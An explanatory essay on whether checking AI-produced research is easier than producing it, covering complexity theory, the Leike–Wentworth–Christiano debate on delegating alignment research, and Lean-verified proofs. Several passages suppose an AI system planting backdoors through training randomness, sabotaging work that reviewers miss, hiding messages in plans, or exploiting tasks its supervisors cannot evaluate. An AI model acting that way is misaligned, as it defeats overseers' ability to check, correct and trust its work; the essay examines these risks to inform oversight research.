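# Whether checking AI research claims is easier than producing them

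## What does it mean for checking to be easier than producing?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and it distinguishes finding an answer from checking one already found. For many problems, checking seems to take far less computation. This difference now matters in artificial intelligence (AI) research because AI systems write proofs, code and whole papers, and somebody has to decide which are right. Jan Leike has led teams at OpenAI and Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend). He bases much of his case for delegating alignment research to AI on the premise that people can evaluate such work more easily than they can do it. Whether he is right depends on the kind of result and on what "easier" means.

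### A puzzle with ten numbers

Some of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79, 85, 92 and 103 may add up to exactly 250, and the straightforward way to find out is to try every selection. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 selections, or 1,023 without the empty one. If they are ordered so that each differs from the last by a single number, the search takes at most 1,023 additions or subtractions, each followed by a comparison with 250. Checking a proposed answer, such as 23, 58, 66 and 103, takes three additions (81, 147, 250), one comparison, and a glance to confirm that all four numbers are on the list.

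Computer scientists call this puzzle subset sum, and the gap between finding an answer and checking one widens quickly as the list grows. With 100 numbers there are about 1.3 × 10^30 selections, and a machine testing a billion of them per second would need some 40 trillion years. Checking a proposed answer still takes at most 99 additions. Splitting the list in half and matching partial sums cuts the search to roughly 2^50 steps, and if the numbers are small, a table of reachable totals gives the answer quickly. But no known method avoids exponential growth on every list of long numbers.

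The four numbers handed over are a certificate, extra information that makes a claim quick to check. Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (2022) gives the standard definitions. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves within n^k + k steps for every input of length n, where k is a fixed number. A problem is in NP if it has a fast checking procedure R such that the answer for an input w is yes exactly when R(w, y) holds for some string y no longer than |w|^k. In subset sum, w is the list with its target, y is the selection, and R checks that the selection adds up to the target. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. Lecture slides from Purdue University show that any problem in NP can be solved in exponential time by trying every possible certificate. The P versus NP question is whether there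 is always a fundamentally faster way.

The definition requires a certificate only when the answer is yes. Some "no" answers also have a short justification. For example, if all the numbers are even and the target is odd, the puzzle has no solution. But nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that works for every list without a solution.

Most complexity theorists believe that P differs from NP. As evidence, though not proof, Cook points to the many programmers and engineers who have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems and failed. These are the hardest problems in NP, subset sum among them, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (December 2026) notes that whether P equals NP remained an open question even after OpenAI and Anthropic had announced a run of results in complexity theory that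 autumn. Expectations of a proof have changed, though. In June, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that he did not expect one in his lifetime. By November, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, his colleague Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that one might not be far off.

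### What a check costs

Cook extends the idea beyond puzzles. If P equalled NP, he writes, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, because computers can check formal proofs quickly. He thinks something similar would be true of aircraft wings and physical theories, provided there is an efficient algorithm for recognising a good result. For most research there is no such algorithm. Checking takes experts' time and computing time, and the checker may still be wrong.

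Understanding a proof can take people far longer than it took an AI model to produce it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model, which had used about three hours of heavy computing per solved problem. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, recounts that Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent essentially all her time for several weeks trying to understand the proof, with help from several colleagues and an AI model. The release included a machine-checkable version, so the proof was already probably right, and most of her effort went into understanding it, which is a separate task from deciding whether it is right. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems.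 Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians likewise believed OpenAI's 166-page solution to a famous problem about fluid flow but had so far learned very little from it.

Comparing the work of producing with the work of checking is meaningless without the checker's error rate, which people often leave unstated. A checker who accepts everything does no work. Suppose somebody submits the product of two 900-digit numbers. Redoing the multiplication by the school method takes 810,000 single-digit multiplications and, barring slips, catches every wrong answer. Casting out nines takes about 3,600 digit additions. It uses the sum of each number's digits to find its remainder on division by 9, then tests whether the remainders are consistent. This method accepts one in nine answers that are wrong at random. Adding a similar test for division by 11 doubles the work and reduces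 that share to about one in 99. So checking can take as much work as producing, or around a hundredth as much, depending on how many wrong answers the checker will accept.

Those rates hold for random errors. Someone who knows which two tests are coming can add 99 to the true product and pass both every time. The checker can counter this by picking the divisor at random after the answer is in, which takes a little more work. In research too, a false acceptance rate measured on honest mistakes is a poor guide to how often a check will accept claims that somebody has shaped to pass it.

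Peer review is a check with no error rate set in advance. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a claimed proof that P differs from NP. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument falls far short of a proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for SAT (the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true). The blog Computational Complexity (2025) published a paragraph calling on the journal to withdraw the paper, and later linked to a reply from its authors without endorsing it.

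### Producing, checking and deciding

Arguments about checking often conflate three tasks: producing one correct item, checking an item that someone submits, and deciding whether any given item is correct. These tasks can rank in almost any order of difficulty.

Writing a computer program that eventually halts is trivial. If somebody submits a program and claims that it halts within a million steps, a checker can test the claim by running it for a million steps. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. With composite numbers (whole numbers that have a divisor other than 1 and themselves), the hard part is finding such a divisor, and much of internet security depends on that difficulty. Checking a proposed divisor takes one division, and Cook notes that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any given number is composite.

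In AI research, a developer who wants to show that one model has no backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) can choose a model that is easy to reason about and keep records of its training. An auditor who receives the model with those records has a narrower job than one who receives an unknown model from a stranger. Building a test that gives the right verdict on every possible model is much harder than either job. A theorem that no such test exists would not prevent an auditor from showing that a particular well-documented model has no backdoor, though doing so would not provide a test for other models.

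### The forms a research claim can take

How much work it takes to check a claim also depends on the claim's logical form. "Some prompt makes this chatbot reveal its hidden instructions" is an existence claim, so one working prompt proves it. "No prompt makes it do so" is a universal claim, so one working prompt would disprove it, but it remains unproven even after a thousand prompts have failed.

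A long computation about Sweden shows how much the two forms can differ on the same subject. According to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 Swedish places in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could confirm that this trip existed. By June, researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, only 69 fewer than Helsgaun's. It took them until May 2004 to prove that his trip was the shortest, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

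A claim that something exists is only as easy to check as the example given for it. In 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős that among n points in the plane, at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs lie exactly one unit apart (roughly, that the count grows barely faster than n). According to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the model constructed sets with n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10^-38. Nobody can confirm this by counting pairs, because the factor n^ε only reaches 2 when n has about 3 × 10^37 digits. A checker has to read the proof that the construction works for ever larger n.

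Universal claims are sometimes easy to check, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases. People disagree about how often such proofs can be found. Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity that a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every fast algorithm, including bizarre ones that do nothing resembling a search. A reader objected in the comments that Turing's theorem also rules out infinitely many algorithms, and its proof is simple. Another replied that Turing's theorem rules out algorithms no matter how long they run, which is much easier to prove than a statement about algorithms with limited time. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a universal claim about computation with limited resources. The claim, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is that no circuit of additions and multiplications whose size is polynomial in n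 can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for n×n tables of numbers. If the proofs are right, a checker never has to look at individual circuits. Proofs that cover so many cases are mostly missing for large neural networks.

A rate claim is a claim about how often something happens, such as "this model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary conversations". A single conversation can't refute this claim and can hardly support it. The checker needs a fair sample and has to know what it was drawn from. Aaronson first wrote that OpenAI's model had solved 5% of the 8,000 open problems put to it. After readers corrected him, he changed this to about 10% of roughly 4,000. Checking all 372 published results would not have exposed the mistake, which was in the number of problems attempted.

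Comparison claims set one method against another, for instance "this training method reaches the same score as the old one with half the computing". A checker has to run both methods and tune the old one as carefully as the new, so checking a comparison can require at least two experiments. Some comparisons can be proved instead. Aaronson describes an algorithm, built on an idea from an Anthropic model, for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. It takes about n^1.9992 steps, where researchers had long believed that n^2 was essentially the best possible. For a list of a billion numbers, the two expressions differ by less than 2%, before counting any constant factors. The proof shows that the new algorithm takes fewer steps on long enough lists, but someone would have to measure which program runs faster on an actual computer.

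Explanations, or claims about why something happens, tend to be hard to check because the checker has to rule out other explanations that fit the same data. For example, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. His reason is that a neural network learns most when it can make many updates in quick succession, each with a clear signal of success or failure. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because hard-to-check tasks may be missing from the record. A proper test would hold the difficulty of tasks fixed and vary only how easy they are to check.

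### From Sudoku to a diet

Wei ranks tasks by how hard they are to check relative to how hard they are to do. Sudoku and crosswords are at one end because they are slow to solve and trivial to check. He also puts the code behind a site like Instagram there, since a team of engineers needs years to write it but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. (A layperson can see whether photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.) For tasks in the middle, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or following someone else's data-processing program, checking and producing take about equal effort. At the other end, checking takes longer than proposing. Anyone can say "Eat only bison and broccoli" in a few seconds, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years.

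Wei illustrates this end of the range with Brandolini's law, that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini coined the adage in 2013. Cook faces a mild version of the problem, since somebody emails him a claimed solution to P versus NP every month or so, according to the University of Toronto's *Stephen Cook*. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, sees the same imbalance in AI-written papers, which take minutes to generate and hours each to review. He advises never relying on a finite checker to review the output of an infinite producer.

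The diet and the Sudoku look like opposites partly because "producing" means something different in each case. A Sudoku solution has to be correct to count as produced, whereas a diet only has to be stated. Suppose that one proposed diet in 100 does any good and that a trial takes five years. Checking one proposal then takes five years, but finding a diet that is known to work takes 100 trials on average, or 500 years of trials. More generally, if making a proposal takes effort g, checking it takes effort c, and a share b of proposals are correct, then guessing and checking until one passes a reliable check takes (g + c)/b on average, which is never less than c. Checking is therefore still easier than producing if producing means arriving at a correct result and knowing it is correct. Brandolini's law is about people who state claims and leave the checking to everyone else. Both can be true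 of the same field. A flood of AI-written papers that take little effort to produce makes Brandolini's law more pressing, but checking a result remains easier than finding one that is known to be correct.

Doing some of the work in advance can also make checking easier, a point Wei emphasizes. With an answer key, marking a competition problem takes seconds. With good test cases, nobody has to read a submitted program line by line. But if writing the key takes time A and m people submit answers, each check takes an average of A/m plus the few seconds of marking. This saves time on an exam that many people take, but not on a question that one person answers once. Test cases also catch only the failures their writer thought of.

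A program may be able to score proposed answers to an open research question even when nobody knows the best answer. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which an AI model proposes solutions and a program grades them, works on problems of this kind. Nobody needs to know the best packing to write a program that measures a submitted one, and the program can then grade thousands of attempts with very little computation. It can confirm that a packing fits and measure the outer hexagon, but it can't determine whether a smaller one exists.

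## Does complexity theory show that checking is easier in general?

Leike wants AI systems to produce most alignment research and people to evaluate it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argues that this would speed up the research substantially because evaluation is easier than generation, which he calls a very general principle. The AI systems would not have to be fully trustworthy, since people would throw away any output they couldn't rigorously evaluate. So the plan depends on how much people can evaluate and how long it takes them.

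Leike first cites the widespread belief that P differs from NP, which would make checking easier than finding for a large class of problems. The rest of his support comes from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones but couldn't build one. Companies judge employees in a fraction of the time the employees spend working, and if those judgements were worthless, companies that skipped them would do better. He also mentions a market where buyers can't evaluate what they buy. Testing nutritional supplements takes expensive laboratory equipment, and many supplements on sale don't contain what the label promises.

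The example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. In an experiment, two committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. But if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that the second committee rejects 46% of the papers the first one accepts. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike claims only that evaluation is easier for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

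He also gave exceptions in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a 2023 talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. He said that encrypting something is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is yours. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. Cryptographers designed them that way, so how easy something is to check can depend on how people choose to make it.

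Two caveats in the essay matter more for alignment. First, somebody may deliberately make an output hard to evaluate. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would approve the training code. Second, reviewers can't test code they suspect is dangerous by running it. Leike concedes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

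Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would be in trouble even without AI, because a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. This is a reason to hope that evaluation is easier, but it is weak evidence that it is. People are also better placed to evaluate each other's work than an AI system's. A colleague's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but training an AI system to win reviewers' approval favours anything they approve, including errors they can't see.

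### What P ≠ NP leaves out

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that complexity theory does not show that checking is easier in general. NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly with a certificate, so even if P differs from NP, that does not show that checking is easier than finding for problems outside NP. Wentworth reads the conjecture that P differs from NP as the much less impressive claim that checking is easier than finding where checking is easy.

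His counterexample is checking whether a program halts. Anyone can write a program that halts, but Turing's theorem shows that no method can check this for every program, and even a short program can be intractable. For example, one could go through every possible proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and halt if it finds a proof of a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but Kurt Gödel showed that nobody can then prove this from the axioms themselves.

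In this comparison, the producer picks one convenient program and hands over only that program, while the checker has to handle any program. One commenter offered a similar example with semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes. Multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633. A checker who sees only 8,633 has to factor it, which is infeasible when the number is long enough. But the producer knows the factors, and a checker who receives them as a certificate needs only one multiplication and two fast tests of whether a number is prime. Similarly, someone who writes a program so that it halts knows why it halts and can explain it. These examples therefore show that checking can be harder than producing when the producer withholds the certificate, but they don't show that it is harder when the checker can insist on getting one.

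The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy made a related objection, that P and NP are classes of problems, not of particular proof systems. Suppose that, for some yes-or-no problem, an algorithm A finds a proof in a proof system S1 whenever one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none. We can then define a second system, S2, in which every "proof" is blank. To check the blank proof for an input x, we run A on x and accept if A finds a proof in S1. Checking in S2 therefore takes no more work than finding in S1. So if we can choose any proof system for a fixed problem, checking can't be harder than finding.

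Kosoy is right, but her argument is a formal version of the remark that a checker can always solve the problem from scratch. This is of little help to anyone who wants to delegate, because repeating the work saves nothing and may be beyond the checker's ability. The argument also assumes an algorithm A that always finishes, which doesn't exist for the halting problem. Kosoy herself calls this part trivial. The other part, she says, is that for some problems, arguably many, checking is feasible in some proof system while finding is infeasible in all of them. That limits Wentworth's objection without refuting it, because it doesn't establish which research problems are of this kind.

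### Sending the work back

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, doubted that the halting example had much to do with delegation. He compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a pile of 12 inches. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take precise instruments and a philosophical discussion of what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts, and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can ask for a different program. A client only has to recognise some good submissions and can reject everything unclear.

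Wentworth answered that this works when difficult cases turn up by accident. A producer who wants to fool the client will look for a submission that doesn't seem difficult, such as a program that seems certain to halt, and the client won't reject it. Rejecting unclear work therefore protects the client only from flaws that leave them unsure.

Christiano replied that somebody else could point those flaws out. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard because an attacker can hide it anywhere, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, and AI systems could find the holes. Leike makes the same argument, saying that if somebody tells him which line of code fails and on which input, he can check the report much more easily than he could find the bug. Christiano asked for examples of holes that are hard to confirm even after someone points them out. He had looked at results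 from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

Wentworth wasn't persuaded by the lack of examples of flaws that are hard to confirm. Such flaws are also hard to recognise as examples, so he would expect to see few of them even if they were common. He suggested juries as indirect evidence, since their unreliability implies that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly exposed a problem in the other's case. Another commenter objected that juries might be unreliable for other reasons, such as unclear instructions from the court.

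Christiano answered the main point better by arguing that difficulty comes in degrees. People can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see whether these are common. With software, they can also settle an argument by carrying out the attack. His view is therefore testable where such a demonstration is possible. It is harder to test for a claim like "this training method will fail on models far more capable than today's", because nobody can run that experiment yet.

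The two also disagreed about how many faults a checker has to catch. Wentworth said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't need to find every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He said delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching faults.

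Whether a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough depends on what happens when one gets through. Suppose an AI system sabotages ten pieces of work and reviewers have a 30% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. They have a 97% chance of catching at least one, but a more than 99.99% chance of missing at least one. Such a review is useful if people can respond to the first discovery by withdrawing the system and rechecking all its work, but not if a single piece of sabotage does irreversible damage. The reviewers' misses may not be independent, either. A commenter on Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) warned that closely related AI models would make the same subtle errors, leaving no independent group to correct them.

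Near the end of the exchange, another participant asked what happens when the AI system has no more flaws to report. The client wants work without flaws, but unreported flaws may remain after every reported one is fixed. Christiano had left the discussion by then.

### "Some" and "every"

Complexity theorists separate confirming one flaw from confirming that there are none by means of quantifiers: "there is some", written ∃, and "for every", written ∀. A small formula shows how these combine. Let p, q and y each be true or false, and let

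F(p, q, y) = (p or y) and (q or not y).

The variables p and q can stand for two safeguards that a training method can include, and y for a feature that an input may have. Safeguard p is needed for inputs without the feature, and q for inputs with it. The model behaves safely when F is true.

| Safeguards in the method | Input without the feature (y false) | Input with the feature (y true) |
| --- | --- | --- |
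| Neither | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Only p | Safe | Unsafe |
| Only q | Unsafe | Safe |
| Both | Safe | Safe |

"Some method is safe on some input", or ∃p ∃q ∃y F(p, q, y), is an existence claim, and any cell marked "safe" proves it. NP is the class of problems of this form where F is quick to compute and the strings are not too long.

"Every method is safe on every input", or ∀p ∀q ∀y F(p, q, y), is a universal claim. It is false here, and any cell marked "unsafe" refutes it. Problems of this form make up a class called coNP. A "no" answer to a coNP problem always has a short certificate, the counterexample, but most complexity theorists doubt that every "yes" answer has a short certificate.

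The statement "Some method is safe on every input", or ∃p ∃q ∀y F(p, q, y), has a "some" followed by an "every". It is true because of the bottom row. Problems of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP are on the first level, and each further switch between "some" and "every" adds a level.

Suppose an AI system announces that the method with both safeguards is safe on every input. Naming the method supplies the "some", so nobody has to search the four rows. The checker still has to verify ∀y F(true, true, y) for both columns. If inputs had 100 such features instead of one, there would be 2^100 columns, as many as there are selections in the subset-sum puzzle with 100 numbers. Finding the training method may have been the hard, creative part of the research, but the method alone is not a certificate that it is safe on every input. If the outcome of training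 also depends on random choices, the claim has to cover all of those too.

The checker doesn't always have to check every column. When p and q are both true, each bracket in the formula contains something true whatever y is, so F is true for every input. The same argument would cover 100 features if every bracket contained a safeguard that was switched on. Individual claims in coNP can therefore have very short proofs. Without such a proof, the checker can test a sample of inputs, but sampling only bounds how often the model fails and can't rule out failure.

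A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* sorted some safety questions by complexity class. Whether a plan is free of hidden messages looks more like coNP than NP, because seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to verify that nothing is hidden in it. Whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world might be more like PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. It also includes many questions about who wins a long game, because each move by one side has to work against every reply by the other.

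Leike uses levels too, and in the discussion of his talk, he and an audience member both compared them to the polynomial hierarchy. The first level contains tasks that people can evaluate reliably by themselves. The second contains tasks they can evaluate with the help of an AI assistant that has learned only from first-level tasks. For example, people can evaluate a large program if the assistant searches for bugs and they confirm the ones it finds. Alignment research on the second level is research with no flaw that people could confirm if someone pointed it out.

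In the language of quantifiers, a proposal x is acceptable if, for every possible criticism y, people who inspect y find that it isn't a real flaw. People can inspect each criticism they are shown, but the assistant has to search through all the possible ones. If it finds a flaw, people can confirm it, but if it finds none, they have to trust its search. Leike said that knowing when to trust the assistant was a core open problem. He worried that an AI system might recognise that its supervisors couldn't evaluate a task and then do whatever it liked. On the third level, the criticisms may themselves have flaws that people need help to find. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, is one proposal for handling these longer chains of claims and objections.

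### Worst cases and ordinary problems

Even for problems in NP, the P versus NP question is about the worst case. If P differs from NP, then every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs could be rare and unlike any that people want to solve. SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use software to solve enormous SAT formulas that come from testing computer chips. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo gave the name Heuristica to a possible world in which P differs from NP but problems in NP are easy on typical inputs. Nobody has proved that we don't live in it. Cryptography would be impossible there, because it relies on problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key.

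Complexity classes also classify infinite families of questions, while a research question is usually a single question. A commenter on Wentworth's post illustrated this with halting. Whether any single program halts is technically computable, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Complexity theory assigns no difficulty to "Does this training method make models more honest?", because the question belongs to no agreed family, has no length n that could grow, and has no procedure R for checking its answer.

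Researchers have recently had reason to doubt even their assumptions about the size of the gap between solving and checking within NP. The exponential time hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three terms, grows exponentially in the worst case. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI published what it described as a refutation, an algorithm that takes subexponential time. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic announced one too.

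Lean, software that verifies every step of a formally written proof, accepted a formal version of OpenAI's proof that establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. In Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the three warn against treating their involvement as certification. If the result holds up, solving the hardest 3-SAT formulas takes far less time than many researchers had assumed, at least when the formulas are long enough. Checking a proposed solution still takes a single pass through the formula.

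The new algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but these don't settle P versus NP either. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks the original problem still needs new mathematical methods. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't answer Wentworth's objection, because the objection already assumes that P ≠ NP.

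### How large does the gap have to be?

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that he and Christiano mainly disagree about whether checking solutions is generally easy. He considers this a stronger claim than the claim that checking is easier than producing. Commenters disputed this account of Christiano's views, but the distinction matters because checking can be easier than producing by too small a margin to be of much use.

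Multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers) shows how the gap between producing an answer and checking it can shrink without disappearing. The school method for multiplying two n×n matrices A and B takes n^3 multiplications of single entries. To check a proposed product C, a checker can pick a column r of n random numbers and compare C times r with A times (B times r), which takes 3n^2 multiplications. If the random numbers come from a range of a million, a wrong product passes at most one time in a million. For n = 10,000, the check takes 300 million multiplications and the school method takes a trillion, over 3,000 times as many. Root.cz reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. For n = 10,000, n^2.25 is a billion, only about three times the work of the check. This comparison ignores constant factors,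 which could be large enough to make the new method useless at that size.

When the AI system does the guessing in guess-and-check, people only have to do the checking. If a reliable check takes c hours and a share b of submissions are sound, they spend an average of c/b hours for each sound result. Delegation saves them time only if that is less than they would need to produce the result themselves. The conference figures that Leike cites easily meet this condition. With 1,000 hours to write a paper, 12 to review it and one sound submission in ten, people would spend 120 hours per sound paper. But reviewers miss a lot in those 12 hours, and Leike wants people to scrutinise automated alignment research more intensely than that, since it may shape how developers build the next generation of AI systems.

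By 2026 Leike was describing automated alignment research as a "hard fuzzy task", and in *Alignment is not solved* he writes that his team hadn't made much progress on such tasks, even though its research focused on overseeing AI on them for a good part of 2025. He doesn't think this blocks the plan, because progress is measurable in several areas of alignment research, and elsewhere people could let AI models try many ideas, filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also argues that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Both positions require an estimate, for each type of research, of the gap in difficulty between producing it and checking it, and the general principle can't supply that estimate.

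For some types, checking could be easier than producing, and delegation could still take more time than it saves. Suppose people need 1,000 hours to write a sound argument that a model is safe, and 200 hours to decide whether somebody else's argument is sound. If one in ten of the AI system's arguments is sound, people will spend 2,000 hours checking for each sound argument they get, twice the time they would need to write one themselves.

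## What does a machine-checked proof settle, and what does it leave unchecked?

The gap in difficulty between producing and checking is widest for formal proofs, which people or AI systems write in a language that lets a computer check each step.

### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formal proofs are checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

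Lean treats a proof as an object that it can inspect. A proof of "P and Q", for instance, is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", we write a function that takes the pair (p, q) and returns (q, p). A small program called the kernel confirms that q proves Q and p proves P, so the swapped pair proves "Q and P". A proof that something holds for every whole number is also a function, one that takes any number n and returns a proof for n. The kernel checks the function once, without trying any numbers, so a finite file can prove a claim about all of them.

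A finished formal proof is a certificate that the kernel checks, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Besides its rules of logic, Lean has three standard axioms, which are statements that proofs may use without proving them. Roughly, two statements are equal if each implies the other, a proof may pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and a proof may treat equivalent things as equal.

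### Six weeks of search and three minutes of checking

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some that mathematicians already understood, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in Lean that he had found with the company's AI model Claude.

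According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge began serious work on the problem on 6 October, made the breakthrough on 15 November, and reached a more general version the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

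The proof has about 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, which Lean calls modules. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted a log of his checks on the day of the release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he records that every module compiled without errors. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64.

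The search ran from 6 October to 16 November, which is 41 days, or 59,040 minutes. That is about 2,100 times as long as nanoda's check and 18,000 times as long as con-leche's. These ratios are rough because they compare elapsed time, and con-leche's run adds up to about three and a half hours of single-threaded work. They also leave out how much computing Claude used and more than a century and a half of earlier attempts by other people.

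Other checks took longer. Lean's official kernel uses only one thread, and it was still checking the exported proof when Sutherland updated his log that evening. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that this run was still going as of 22 November. By then the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof. They list the official kernel among the checkers that had examined the export, so presumably somebody else's run had finished. Their announcement came the day after the release, though Hindustan Times had expected the review to take weeks.

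### Is it the right theorem?

The communities' statement answers four questions from Xena's guide *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which came out eight days before the proof. The questions are whether the formal statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. A kernel checks whether the proof is valid, but someone also has to check that the theorem is the one people care about.

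Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the definition, because a statement can be well formed and false. It wouldn't accept a proof of this statement, but other mistakes produce statements that are true and much easier to prove than the intended one.

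The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the zeros that mathematicians already understood. The zeta function is infinite at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the formal statement excludes that point. A reader who missed such a convention could easily misjudge the statement.

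This definition comes from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, not from Alpöge. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it. That paper came out more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. To rule out a substitution, community members put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland also found that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

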